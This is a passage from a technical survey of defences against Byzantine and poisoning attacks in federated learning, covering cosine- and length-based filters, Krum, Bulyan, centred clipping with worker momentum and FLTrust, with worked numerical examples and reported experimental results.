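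Two sybils can also hide their similarity by adding a random vector to one update and subtracting it from the other, which lowers the cosine similarity between the updates but leaves their sum unchanged. This attack succeeded when the server compared all the weights but failed when it compared only the most influential 10%, because the attackers had hidden their noise in weights that did not affect the result. When the server compared only 1% of the weights, honest workers began to look like colluders and accuracy fell.

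In another attack, Sybils sent poisoned updates only when the cosine similarity between those updates was low enough. With a limit of 0.01, an attacker needed at least ten Sybils for every honest worker who held examples of the targeted class. This requirement makes the attack difficult only where new identities are hard to obtain.

FoolsGold also has to store a history for every worker and compare every pair of histories. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) says that the memory and the quadratic number of comparisons limit FoolsGold's use with many workers. With the 50 workers Fung and colleagues tried, the calculation took less than 1.5 seconds.

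Distrusting updates that differ from the rest works when honest workers are in the majority and agree fairly closely, but when an attacker runs many fake workers (Sybils) and honest workers' data differ, it is right to distrust updates that resemble each other. It is often unclear which case applies, so a server may need both tests. Fung and colleagues combined FoolsGold with Krum's averaging variant, set to expect one attacker. The combination stopped a lone attacker and five Sybils at the same time, which neither method did alone.

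*ProDiGy* combines both ideas in one score, though it uses Euclidean distance. For each update, the server adds the squared distances to the other updates, leaving out the f − 1 nearest and the f farthest, where f is the number of Byzantine workers. A smaller total gives a higher proximity score. The server then computes a second score by dividing the spread of the update and its f − 1 nearest neighbours by the length of their average. This spread is zero if f attackers send identical vectors. The server weights each update by the product of the two scores and drops the f updates with the lowest weights.

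On strongly non-IID CIFAR-10 data with three Byzantine workers among ten, ProDiGy reached 66.1% accuracy when the attackers all sent the same slightly shifted average, while the next best rule reached 23.7%. When each attacker instead reversed its own update, ProDiGy reached 61.5% and the best alternative 69.4%. These attackers' updates are no more alike than those of honest workers, so ProDiGy's second score does not detect them. When workers also averaged their gradients over time, plain averaging of the workers' updates reached 64.0% against reversal and ProDiGy 46.7%.

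### Comparing parts of an update

Changing a few coordinates of a vector that has many barely affects its cosine with the original. For example, suppose an honest update has a million coordinates and an L2 norm of 3.16, and an attacker adds ten times the typical coordinate size to 100 of them. The cosine between the original and altered updates is still 0.995. But if all 100 coordinates belong to a layer with 1,000 weights, the cosine within that layer is only about 0.30. This is the main argument for testing each part of a model separately.

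*Secure Federated Learning Against Model Poisoning Attacks via Client Filtering* (Yaldiz, Zhang and Avestimehr, 2023) introduces CosDefense, which examines only the last layer. Yaldiz and colleagues trained ten models separately on non-IID digits and found that the models differed most in their last layers, because those layers respond strongly to the mix of labels.

The method uses an unusual reference, the last-layer weights of the current model. The server computes the absolute cosine similarity between these weights and each worker's last-layer update, rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1, and rejects the updates that score above the mean. The rescaling does not affect which updates are rejected.

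A high score is suspicious because honest updates were nearly perpendicular to the weights and the average score rose sharply when an attack began. The noise model may explain this rise. The attackers sent reversed averages of honest gradients, and an average of seven honest updates has a cosine of 0.66 with the true gradient, compared with 0.32 for a single update. If the true gradient has any component along the weights, the absolute cosine between an attacker's update and the weights is therefore about twice that of an honest update.

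The tests used 100 workers, 30 of them Byzantine, and the server sampled ten workers per round. The attack began in round 200 of 1,000. The table gives final accuracy with somewhat non-IID data.

| Dataset | Plain average | Krum | Median after clipping | CosDefense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 9.8% | 9.8% | 19.3% | 83.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 10.0% | 10.0% | 21.2% | 67.6% |
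| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 10.0% | 10.0% | 20.9% | 52.0% |

These are large gains over rules that failed completely, but they were measured on one kind of attack, by attackers who did not adapt to the detector. An adaptive attacker can score zero by removing the component of its update that lies along the last-layer weights. Colluders can also let one worker be caught so that the others pass. If that worker sends an update parallel to the weights, it scores 1 and raises the mean score of ten workers to at least 0.1, so every colluder scoring below 0.1 passes.

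*Byzantine-robust Federated Learning via Cosine Similarity Aggregation* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) presents CKADA, which divides the model more finely, into convolutional kernels. These are small blocks of weights in an image classifier that each detect a local pattern. For each kernel, the server compares the worker's gradient with its own and removes the worker's gradient for that kernel if the angle between them is obtuse. The rest of the update stays in the aggregate.

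Zhu and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 67% over other angle-based rules and up to 89% over distance-based ones, in simulations with the image classifiers AlexNet, ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet under two attacks. These are the largest gains, so they are a poor guide to the typical gain.

Small blocks also produce more false alarms, because noise has fewer coordinates over which to cancel. In the noise model with a perfect reference, an honest gradient forms an obtuse angle with the reference 16% of the time for a kernel of nine weights, 4% of the time for 27 weights, and almost never for 576.

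### Cosine distance inside Krum and related rules

García-Márquez and colleagues apply existing aggregation rules to each layer separately and join the results into one update. In one of their networks, one layer has 1.6 million weights and another has only about 600, so the large layer almost entirely determines any distance computed over the whole model. They also replace Euclidean distance with cosine distance, with and without the layerwise calculation.

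The table shows average accuracy when attackers trained on randomly relabelled examples. As implemented in these experiments, GeoMed selects the update with the smallest total squared distance to all others, and Bulyan averages the five updates with the best Krum scores.

| Rule and data | Original | Layer by layer | Cosine | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum, CIFAR-10 | 83.6% | 86.0% | 83.8% | 84.6% |
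| Krum, non-IID celebrity photographs | 72.3% | 84.1% | 85.7% | 88.7% |
| GeoMed, non-IID celebrity photographs | 87.6% | 80.5% | 85.8% | 89.7% |
| Bulyan, CIFAR-10 | 82.6% | 82.7% | 94.6% | 94.3% |
| Bulyan, non-IID celebrity photographs | 82.9% | 75.7% | 90.4% | 89.9% |

The combination beats the original rule in every row, but either change alone can make it worse. Bulyan gains most from the cosine. García-Márquez and colleagues suggest this is because it uses several updates, but the Euclidean version also averages five. Bulyan's accuracy rose just as much without an attack, from 82.8% to 94.6% on CIFAR-10, so the cosine mainly helped it choose better honest updates.

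Working layer by layer does not strengthen Krum's guarantee if the gradient and the noise are both spread evenly over the model. The argument that it does is based on the guarantee weakening as the number of dimensions grows. But the guarantee depends on the ratio between the gradient's length and the noise. A single layer has a shorter gradient as well as less noise, so this ratio is the same in every layer as in the whole model.

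Cosine distance ignores length, so every update also had to be clipped to the median length. Clipping was most needed in models with batch-normalisation layers, because a very long update to one such layer can make the whole model useless.

### How far a long update can push sideways

Every rule that looks only at the cosine has this weakness. An update of length 20 with a cosine of 0.1 to the true gradient contributes 20 × 0.1 = 2 along the gradient, twice as much as an honest update. It also contributes

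√(20² − 2²) ≈ 19.9

at right angles to it. If ten of 50 workers send this same vector, the average has a component of 1.2 along the gradient and almost 4 sideways. At a learning rate of 1/L, the loss can rise by up to 7.5/L. Without the attack, it would fall by at least 0.41/L.

A stricter threshold does not help, because the attackers can point their updates exactly along the gradient and still make the step overshoot. With ten such updates of length 20, the loss can rise by at most 6.8/L.

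The server can reduce the damage by clipping the sideways updates to 3.16, the length of an honest update. Each then contributes 0.32 along the gradient and 3.1 sideways, and the loss is certain to fall by at least 0.22/L, about half as much as without the attack.

### When honest workers fail the test

Non-IID data lower honest cosines in a way that a better reference cannot repair. The effect is clearest at the end of training. *Clustered Federated Learning* (2019) considers workers whose data call for different models. Training stops where the average gradient is zero, but the individual gradients need not be zero there. If a share p of the workers has gradient g₁ and the others have g₂, then

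p · g₁ + (1 − p) · g₂ = 0

so g₁ and g₂ point in exactly opposite directions. Without noise, the cosine is 1 within each group and −1 between them. The paper uses this pattern to find out which workers have similar data. A server that keeps the largest cluster would treat the smaller group as Byzantine, although everyone is honest.

Training a separate model for each group would resolve the conflict if the operator can accept more than one model. Otherwise, a lower threshold or a reduced weight preserves some of the minority's influence but admits more false updates.

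A different problem arises with IID workers late in training, when their gradient shrinks but the noise remains. According to *MUDGUARD* (2022), plain cosine similarity is unsuitable once the model converges, because even honest updates then point in different directions. The paper instead uses an adjusted cosine that also depends on the updates' length, and groups the workers with DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters without fixing their number in advance.

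MUDGUARD's faster version reduces every coordinate to its sign, which gives all updates the same length. If two updates differ in sign on h of their d coordinates, their cosine is 1 − 2h/d. But the same noise affects the signs. In the noise model with a gradient of length 0.1, two honest updates agree on only about 50.04% of their signs.

The exponential averaging that helped CGE reduces the noise itself, from 3 to about 0.69 with β = 0.9. This raises an honest worker's cosine to a gradient of length 0.1 from 0.03 to 0.14. In the experiments with *ProDiGy*, such averaging made most robust rules more reliable with IID data but brought no consistent benefit with strongly non-IID data. Averaging reduces a worker's mini-batch noise because that noise changes from round to round, but it doesn't remove the lasting difference between the worker's data and everyone else's.

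The effect of false alarms also depends on whether the workers' data is IID. If it is, and noise alone causes the rejections, the server rejects different workers each round, and losing half of the updates makes the noise in the average about 1.4 times as large. With non-IID data, the server can reject the same workers in every round, as it can with a length test.

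## Harmful updates with ordinary length and direction

An update can pass both a length test and a direction test and still damage the model. The tests reduce the update to two numbers, which leaves almost everything about it unchecked in a model with a million weights.

### The accepted region

Suppose the server rejects any update longer than τ, and any update whose cosine similarity to a reference r is below c. The updates that pass both tests fill a cone around the reference, cut off at distance τ from its tip. If r has length 1, any update u splits into a part along the reference and a part at right angles to it:

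u = a · r + b · p

Here p is a vector of length 1 perpendicular to r. The update passes if √(a² + b²) ≤ τ and a ≥ c · √(a² + b²). Neither condition depends on p, which has only two possible directions in a model with two weights but can point anywhere in a space of 999,999 dimensions in a model with a million.

The tests have to allow large sideways parts because honest updates have them. In the noise model from earlier sections, where the gradient g has length 1 and the noise has length 3, an honest update has a = 1 and b = 3. A cone narrow enough to exclude large sideways parts would therefore exclude every honest worker. The tests do reject random vectors, which are almost perpendicular to the reference, but attackers can choose their vectors deliberately.

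In the table, 10 of the 50 workers send the same accepted vector. The server has a perfect reference, a length limit of 4.74 (1.5 times the honest length) and a cosine threshold of 0.1. The learning rate is 1/L, where L is the smoothness constant of the loss.

| Vector sent by the ten workers | Length | Cosine to g | Sideways shift in the average | Limit on change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary honest updates | 3.16 | 0.32 | none | −0.41/L |
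| g + 3p | 3.16 | 0.32 | 0.60 | −0.25/L |
| Longest vector at the cosine threshold | 4.74 | 0.10 | 0.94 | +0.02/L |

At the edge of the region, the loss is no longer guaranteed to fall. The vector g + 3p does less harm in one round but is harder to detect. It has the same length as an honest update, the same cosine to the gradient, and the same cosine (0.1) and distance to honest updates. But ten Byzantine workers use the same p and can keep it throughout training, while each honest worker's noise points in a different direction and changes every round.

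### One weight or all of them

The sideways direction p can lie along a single weight. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) pointed out that Euclidean distance cannot distinguish two vectors that differ slightly in every coordinate from two that differ enormously in one. Honest updates differ slightly in every coordinate, and over d coordinates these differences add up to a distance that grows like √d, so an attacker can put all of that distance into one coordinate.

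In the noise model with a million weights, the noise in each coordinate is about 3/√1,000,000 = 0.003. A shift of 3 in one weight is therefore a thousand times the ordinary noise in that coordinate, yet the update keeps its ordinary length and cosine. For a model with 72 billion weights, the factor would be about 268,000.

El Mhamdi and colleagues tested such updates against Krum and GeoMed, which picks the submitted update with the smallest total distance to the rest. On CIFAR-10, with 18 of 39 workers Byzantine, the model trained with Krum lost 33% of its accuracy, and GeoMed produced no useful model. On handwritten digits, the attack stopped after 50 epochs (passes through the training data), but neither rule's model recovered in the next 950. The damage depended on the learning rate. With nine of 39 workers Byzantine, both rules failed at an initial rate of 1 but withstood the attack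 at 0.2, where training was slower.

El Mhamdi and colleagues propose Bulyan, which adds a check on each coordinate. With n workers and at most f attackers, the server applies a rule such as Krum repeatedly until it has selected n − 2f updates. For every coordinate, it then averages the n − 4f selected values nearest to the median. This requires n ≥ 4f + 3, so 39 workers can include at most nine attackers. They prove that every coordinate of the result stays within order σ/√d of the honest values, where σ bounds the typical length of the noise and d is the number of coordinates. In their tests, Bulyan matched averaging only the honest updates.

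That bound rules out a large error in any single coordinate, but it still allows small errors across all of them. If all d coordinates are off by σ/√d in a coordinated way, then by the Pythagorean theorem the whole vector is off by σ, which is as large as the full noise of an honest update.

### A little is enough

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, studied this kind of shift. In the form that Xu and colleagues use for gradients, every attacker sends, in each coordinate j,

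μⱼ − z · σⱼ

where μⱼ is the mean of the honest values, σⱼ their standard deviation and z a small positive number. (Baruch and colleagues add the deviations to trained weights instead, which moves the model the same way, because the server subtracts gradients.)

The deviations σⱼ are all positive, while the gradient has coordinates of both signs, so the two vectors tend to be roughly perpendicular. In the noise model the deviation vector has length 3. If it lies exactly at right angles to the gradient and z = 0.3, the shift has length 0.9 and the comparison looks like this:

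| | False update | Honest update |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.35 | 3.16 |
| Cosine to the true gradient | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| Cosine to another honest update | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Squared distance to another honest update | 9.8 | 18 |

The false update is unusually short, but it looks better than the honest ones by every other measure, and for a single round it is better. At a learning rate of 1/L, a step along it lowers the loss by at least 0.095/L, while a step along one honest update could raise the loss by as much as 4/L.

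These updates do harm because they repeat. With ten such workers among 50, the average shifts by 0.18 in the same direction every round. In a single round, noise from the honest workers gives the average a random error of length 0.38, which hides the shift. Averaged over 100 rounds, the noise shrinks to about 0.04, but the shift is still 0.18. If the deviations stay constant, the model stops moving where the true gradient has length 0.18 and cancels the shift. For a bowl-shaped loss, training would then remove about 97% of the initial excess loss.

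Robust rules can do far worse than that. Krum selects a false update because it lies closest to everything else, so the aggregate contains the full shift of 0.9. With many workers and the same proportion of attackers, a coordinate-wise median also equals the attackers' value, because the attackers and the 38% of honest workers whose values lie beyond it together form a majority. Training would stall where the gradient has length 0.9, with about 81% of the excess loss remaining.

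Baruch and colleagues found the same order in their 2019 experiments on CIFAR-10, where the undefended model reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. The middle column gives the relative fall in accuracy when a fifth of the workers shifted every weight by one standard deviation. The last column shows how often the model gave the attackers' chosen label to images with a small bright square in one corner. In this backdoor test, 24% of the workers stayed within 0.2 standard deviations of the mean.

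| Rule | Fall in accuracy | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 80.7% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 84.3% |
| Krum | 66% | 95.1% |

Bulyan's weakness comes from its first stage. With 51 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, this stage keeps 27 updates, which can include all 12 from the Byzantine workers. In that case, the Byzantine workers are 24% of all workers but supply 44% of the values in the second stage. Krum lost a third of its accuracy when only 5% of the workers were Byzantine.

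The plain average is not safe either, since a single update with a large norm can determine the result. It also failed a backdoor test on handwritten digits in which the attackers allowed themselves larger changes.

Baruch and colleagues add that attackers can use their own workers' data to estimate the mean and the deviations if all the data are IID. In the noise model, ten attackers who do this produce an update of length 1.65 with a cosine of 0.61, still well above the 0.32 for honest updates.

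### What Proposition 1 assumes

Proposition 1 in the SignGuard paper by Xu and colleagues includes the earlier result that a slightly shifted update can have a higher cosine similarity to the honest average than some honest updates do. It also shows that the false update can be closer to that average than some honest updates are. Both results assume IID data and a suitable z.

By the attack's definition, the squared length of the shift is z² times the mean squared distance of honest updates from their average. If z is below 1, at least one honest update must lie farther from that average than the false one.

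The proof of the claim about cosines also assumes that the false update is longer than the honest update it is compared with. Xu and colleagues argue that a suitable z achieves this. In the noise model, however, the false update has squared length 1 + 9z², which exceeds the honest update's squared length of 10 only if z is above 1. The proof also uses the claim about distance, which requires z below 1, so no value of z satisfies both conditions. Real honest updates vary in length, so both conditions can hold when the honest update is unusually short.

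The conclusion still holds in the noise model, for a simpler reason. The false update's cosine to the gradient is 1/√(1 + 9z²). When z is below 1, this is higher than the honest 0.32 because the false update contains less noise, which also makes it shorter than an honest one. A lower limit on length could catch it, unless the attackers add sideways components to restore the length. At z = 1, the false update has the same length and cosine as an honest one and has the form g + 3p.

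### Staying within the honest spread

*Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) defines two attacks that limit how far the false update can be from honest updates. Under Min-Max, the false update is no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. Under Min-Sum, the sum of its squared distances to the honest updates is no larger than the largest such sum for an honest update.

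In the noise model, both conditions allow a vector to lie up to about 3 away from the honest average, in any direction. The vector g + 3p satisfies them. So does −2g, whose squared distance to each honest update is 3² + 3² = 18, the same as between two honest updates. A direction test with a good reference would catch −2g, because its cosine to the gradient is −1. An update can therefore stay within the honest spread and still point in an unusual direction. Xu and colleagues state that their analysis of the small shift also applies to Min-Max and Min-Sum.

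Wang, Hu and Zou (2023) argue more generally in *Can We Trust the Similarity Measurement in Federated Learning?* that, for a model with many parameters, a harmful vector can always match an honest one in length, Euclidean distance or cosine similarity while its parameters differ widely. The geometry supports this, because a vector's length and its cosine similarity to a reference determine its distance from that reference, so all three measures together fix only two numbers.

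They tested their attack, Faker, alongside attacks from Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's paper, which they adapted to each defence. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with IID data when 20 of the 100 workers are Byzantine.

| Rule | No attack | Adapted from Shejwalkar and Houmansadr | Faker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 51% | 49% | 36% |
| Upper and lower limits on length | 60% | 59% | 45% |
| FLTrust | 59% | 26% | 23% |
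| FLAME | 54% | 54% | 52% |

The adapted attacks had little effect on the defences other than FLTrust. When each worker held only five of the ten image classes, however, either attack lowered FLAME's accuracy from 42% to 10%, which is no better than guessing. A single Faker worker among 100 usually did modest damage. In the same non-IID setting, it lowered accuracy from 48% to 40% under the length limits and from 45% to 42% under FLTrust.

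These figures probably overstate the danger to a detector that measures updates, because Wang and colleagues compare whole models. A limit on the whole model's length allows changes that a limit on the update's length would reject, as the earlier example of a model of length 100 showed.

### Random subsets and shared directions

Wang and colleagues suggest that the server compare only a random subset of the parameters, drawn after all workers have submitted. Attackers then cannot know in advance which parameters the server will ignore, so they cannot hide their changes there, as they could with FedLNS, which always compares the same normalisation parameters. Wang and colleagues report that the method resists Faker.

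How much the server can detect by checking a subset of weights depends on which weights carry the harmful change. Suppose it checks a random 1% of a million weights each round. If the attackers have added a shift of 3 to one weight, the server misses it in 99% of rounds. When the server does check that weight, the checked part of the false update has about ten times the L2 norm of the same part of an honest one. Over 100 rounds, the server has a 63% chance of catching the shift at least once.

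Computing these signals on a random subset of the weights does not help detect the attack in *A Little Is Enough*, which spreads a small shift over all the weights. In any large random subset, the lengths of the gradient, the noise and the shift all shrink by about the same factor, so the cosines and the ratios between lengths barely change.

Spectral filtering instead looks for the direction the attackers share. The server finds the direction in which the updates vary most and drops the updates that lie farthest out along it. A shift of length s shared by a fifth of the workers adds a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 × s² along its direction. Honest noise also adds variance. With 50 workers, each honest worker's noise vector is nearly perpendicular to the others, so the variance along it is about 9/50 = 0.18.

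| Workers, a fifth of them Byzantine | Variance from honest noise | From a shift of 3 | From a shift of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18 | 1.44 | 0.13 |
| 500 | 0.018 | 1.44 | 0.13 |

With 50 workers, the filter easily detects the shift of 3, but the shift of 0.9 ranks below ordinary noise, so the filter would drop honest updates instead. With 500 workers, both shifts stand out. The method therefore suits large rounds with IID data. With non-IID data, the direction of greatest variance may only separate honest workers whose data differ. Xu and colleagues tested DnC, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's spectral filter, on non-IID data and found that it resisted reversed gradients well but did poorly against the other attacks.

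The amount of computation can also be a problem. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) note in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that aggregation rules based on recent high-dimensional statistics need computation that grows with the square of the number of weights. They also doubt whether a more accurate estimate of the mean always produces a better model.

### Why rules without memory fail

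The shift in *A Little Is Enough* is smaller than the noise in one round but larger than the noise averaged over a hundred rounds, so a server that uses information from earlier rounds has a better chance of detecting it. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that defending against such attacks requires this information.

Suppose a model has one weight and all workers are honest, with each gradient being 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The true gradient is 1 and the noise has standard deviation 3. Suppose in a second case that honest gradients are always 0, but a tenth of the workers are Byzantine and send 10. In both cases, the server receives roughly 90% zeros and 10% tens. A server without memory has to treat the two cases alike. Since the correct gradient is 1 in the first and 0 in the second, its estimate must be wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them. The error recurs every round,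 so more training does not help. A server with memory could distinguish the cases by checking whether the tens come from different workers each round or always from the same ones.

The theorem covers every rule whose result stays the same when someone shuffles the updates among the workers within each round. Krum, Bulyan, the trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise and geometric medians all belong to this class. For a loss that curves upwards at a rate of at least μ, the final loss can exceed the minimum by an amount of order

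δ · σ² / μ

where δ is the Byzantine share and σ² the variance of the noise. The theorem requires at least 4(1 + log t) attackers for t rounds of training, or about 41 for 10,000 rounds, so it does not formally cover a long run with ten.

Memory helps only if the same workers stay Byzantine. If a different group could be Byzantine in every round, the impossibility would extend to all algorithms. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance, so that attackers cannot keep returning under new names. Even with fixed identities, memory is harder to use in federated learning. If the server draws 1% of the workers per round, collecting ten updates from one worker takes about a thousand rounds, and by then the earliest updates are based on an outdated model.

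### Worker momentum

Karimireddy and colleagues have each worker send its momentum, an exponential average of its gradients, instead of its latest gradient. Gupta and colleagues used the same kind of average with CGE, but the server computed it. If the old average has weight β, the momentum covers roughly the last 1/(1 − β) gradients. The noise in honest workers' gradients largely cancels over that period, but a shift that attackers repeat every round does not.

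The table applies this to the noise model, assuming the gradient changes slowly. The false update from the previous example keeps its length of 1.35 and cosine of 0.74 throughout.

| | No momentum | β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of honest noise | 3 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Honest length | 3.16 | 1.21 | 1.02 |
| Honest cosine to the gradient | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Shift in the average if attackers keep z = 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

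With β = 0.9, the false update becomes longer and less aligned with the gradient than honest updates are. To stay as hard to detect as before, attackers must shrink their shift along with the noise, which also reduces the harm. The accepted region can be much narrower too, because honest updates vary less.

Momentum does not replace a robust aggregation rule, since attackers can still send arbitrary vectors. Combined with a rule that meets a certain standard of accuracy, it gives a guarantee that no memoryless rule can offer. After T rounds, the average squared length of the gradient is at most of order

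√( (σ²/T) · (1/n + δ) )

which goes to zero as training continues. The price is time. With 50 workers and δ = 0.2, the term in brackets is 0.22 instead of 0.02, so the same bound takes about 11 times as many rounds, leaving constants aside. The theorem also ties momentum to the learning rate. The longer the planned training, the lower the learning rate and the closer β must be to 1. With a fixed β, some noise always remains for attackers to hide in.

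Some earlier history-based methods permanently expel suspected workers, which Karimireddy and colleagues consider risky. Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) report in *When Clients Are Orchestrated* that centrally coordinated workers evaded several existing defences. They propose checking each worker's updates against its own history.

### Centred clipping

The aggregation rule that Karimireddy and colleagues pair with momentum is centred clipping. Ordinary clipping limits an update's length, which is its distance from zero. Centred clipping limits its distance from a centre v, usually the previous round's aggregate:

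1. The server subtracts v from every worker's momentum vector.
2. It shortens any difference longer than τ to length τ.
3. It averages the differences and adds the result to v.

The server can repeat these steps with the new centre, but one pass was often enough in the experiments. A pass takes about as much computation as finding the lengths of all the updates.

In the example from the first section, three honest workers send (3, 4), (4, 3) and (2, 5), and an attacker sends (−21, −28). Suppose the previous aggregate was (3, 3) and τ is 2. The attacker's difference shrinks from length 39 to 2, and the new aggregate is about (2.7, 3.3), near the honest average of (3, 4). Ordinary clipping at length 7 gave (1.2, 1.6).

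Centred clipping replaces the truncated cone with a ball around the previous aggregate. A false update outside the ball has only as much influence as one on its edge, whether it is too long, reversed or sideways. The remaining harm depends on the radius τ, which has to be large enough for honest updates. In the noise model with β = 0.9, honest updates lie about 0.7 from the gradient, so τ = 0.8 leaves them almost unchanged. If ten of 50 workers always push in one direction, the aggregate settles about 0.2 from the gradient, and its component along the gradient is still 0.8 even if they push directly against it. With ordinary clipping to the honest length of 1.21, ten reversed updates would reduce that component to 0.56.

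Without momentum, τ would have to be about 3.2, and the aggregate could settle 0.8 away from the gradient. Momentum therefore provides most of the protection in this example, because it makes the small radius possible.

The theoretical guarantee for centred clipping is weak in numbers. If ρ² bounds the expected squared distance between two honest updates, then after l passes the expected squared error is at most

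3 · (9.7δ)ˡ · (initial squared error) + 4000 · δ · ρ²

and the proof covers Byzantine shares of up to 10%. At that share, each pass reduces the first term by only 3%, so a good starting centre matters. The second term would be 7,200 in the noise model without momentum, where the squared length of the gradient is 1. Karimireddy and colleagues say that they did not try to optimise these constants. The theorem shows how the error scales with δ and ρ², but an operator cannot use it to choose a radius.

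A 2020 test of centred clipping on CIFAR-10 used 25 workers. Eleven were Byzantine in the inner product manipulation attack, and five in each of the attacks using the small shift, reversed gradients and wrong labels. Without momentum, every robust rule, including centred clipping, lost significant accuracy under the small shift. Momentum generally improved all the rules. With it, centred clipping did best in almost every test, and its accuracy under the small shift and inner product manipulation came very close to that of training without attackers.

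The results barely changed when the researchers varied the clipping radius τ from 0.1 to 1,000 without momentum, which they interpreted as stability. But a radius of 1,000 probably clips almost nothing and leaves a plain average, so the results may also mean that these attacks do little harm to plain averaging, as Baruch and colleagues had found.

In another experiment, with no attackers, Karimireddy and colleagues gave 16 workers handwritten digits in which each class was half as common as the one before. Each worker computed its gradient from a single image. Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median reached only 75% accuracy because they learned the two most common digits and discarded the gradients for the other eight as outliers. Centred clipping avoided this problem because it shortens unusual updates instead of dropping them.

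All these workers drew their data from the same distribution, as the theory assumes. With non-IID data, an honest worker's deviation persists from round to round, just as an attacker's does. Momentum then makes both stand out equally, and a small radius around the previous aggregate limits the influence of both.

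## Combining the two tests when the server has trusted data

A server with some clean data can compute its own update and compare each client's update with it in both length and direction. A length test alone misses a reversed update of ordinary length, and a direction test alone misses a very long update that is mostly perpendicular to the server's. FLTrust, from Cao and colleagues, is the best-known design that combines the two tests.

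### How FLTrust weights the updates

The server holds a root dataset, typically of about 100 examples that its staff have collected and labelled. Each round has four steps:

1. The server trains the current model on the root dataset, just as a worker would on its own data, and obtains its own update u₀.
2. It computes the cosine cᵢ between u₀ and each worker's update uᵢ. The worker's trust score sᵢ is cᵢ if the cosine is positive and zero otherwise.
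3. It rescales every update to the length of u₀.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their scores.

The aggregate a is therefore

a = ( Σ sᵢ · (‖u₀‖ / ‖uᵢ‖) · uᵢ ) / Σ sᵢ

Suppose the server's update is (1, 0) and three workers send the updates below.

| Update | Length | Trust score | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| (−20, 0) | 20 | 0 | (−1, 0) |
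| (10, 17.3) | 20 | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.87) |

The weighted sum is (0.89, 0.91) and the scores add up to 1.3, so the aggregate is about (0.68, 0.70). A plain average would have given (−3.1, 6.0).

With this formula, the aggregate is never longer than the server's update, and it makes an acute angle with that update if at least one score is positive. Both hold however many workers are Byzantine. But the limit on length also applies when nobody attacks. Once the model fits the root dataset perfectly, the server's update shrinks to zero and training stops, even if the workers' data could still improve the model.

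Attackers can also score higher than honest workers. In the noise model from earlier sections, an honest update scores 0.32 against a perfect reference, while an attacker who sends a noise-free vector at 45 degrees to the reference scores 0.71. Ten such attackers among 50 workers get 36% of the weight. If they all deviate from the reference in the same direction, the aggregate moves 0.25 perpendicular to the reference for every 0.46 along it.

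### What the experiments found

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets, mostly with 100 workers, 20 of them malicious. Every worker took one local step in each round. On most datasets, the workers' data were moderately non-IID. The table shows the test error on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Plain average | Krum | Coordinate-wise median | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 54% | 25% | 18% |
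| Wrong labels | 21% | 56% | 45% | 18% |
| Optimised against Krum | 24% | 90% | 64% | 18% |
| Optimised against the median and trimmed mean | 81% | 51% | 75% | 20% |
| Optimised against FLTrust | 90% | 58% | 82% | 20% |

On all six datasets, FLTrust's error under these attacks was at most four percentage points higher than the plain average's error with no attack. In a backdoor test, attackers multiplied their updates by the number of workers. The backdoor worked on at most 3% of the attackers' inputs under FLTrust, compared with 100% under the plain average on CIFAR-10.

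To see which parts of the method matter, Cao and colleagues removed or changed them one at a time. These are test errors on non-IID handwritten digits:

| Variant | No attack | Attack on the median | Scaled backdoor | Attack on FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 5% | 6% | 5% | 6% |
| Negative scores kept | 28% | 90% | 94% | 90% |
| No rescaling | 5% | 8% | 94% | 6% |
| Only long updates rescaled | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
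| Server's update included with score 1 | 7% | 10% | 8% | 94% |

Training on the root dataset alone gave an error of 21%, so the workers contribute a great deal even when some are malicious.

Keeping negative scores badly distorts the aggregate because the weighted sum of updates is divided by the sum of the scores. Cao and colleagues say that an update with a negative cosine still has a negative effect on the aggregate, but multiplying a backward vector by a negative score gives a forward one. In the worked example, the reversed update's score of −1 would lower the sum of the scores from 1.3 to 0.3, so the aggregate would grow to about (6.3, 3.0). A second reversed update would make that sum negative and turn the aggregate backward, to about (−4.1, −1.3).

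Without rescaling, the scaled backdoor ruins the model, while the attack designed for FLTrust has almost no effect. That attack always sends vectors of the same length as the server's update, so removing the rescaling does not make it stronger. The 94% in the last row is harder to explain, because including the server's update should only pull the aggregate towards that update.

### How good the root dataset must be

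On the non-IID digits, Cao and colleagues varied the size of the root dataset from 50 to 500 examples. A hundred examples were enough to withstand the attacks, and adding more reduced the errors only slightly.

Bias in the root examples mattered much more. Another experiment increased the share of the 100 root examples drawn from a single class. An unbiased sample takes 10% from each class.

| Share from one class | Digits, no attack | Digits, attack on FLTrust | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attack on FLTrust |
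|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 6% | 18% | 20% |
| 40% | 6% | 8% | 18% | 27% |
| 60% | 8% | 13% | 21% | 68% |
| 80% | 11% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Testing without attackers does not reliably show how much skewed root data weakens the defense. When 60% of the root examples come from one class, the model trained on CIFAR-10 loses only three points of accuracy if everyone is honest, but 50 points under attack.

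### The attack designed for FLTrust

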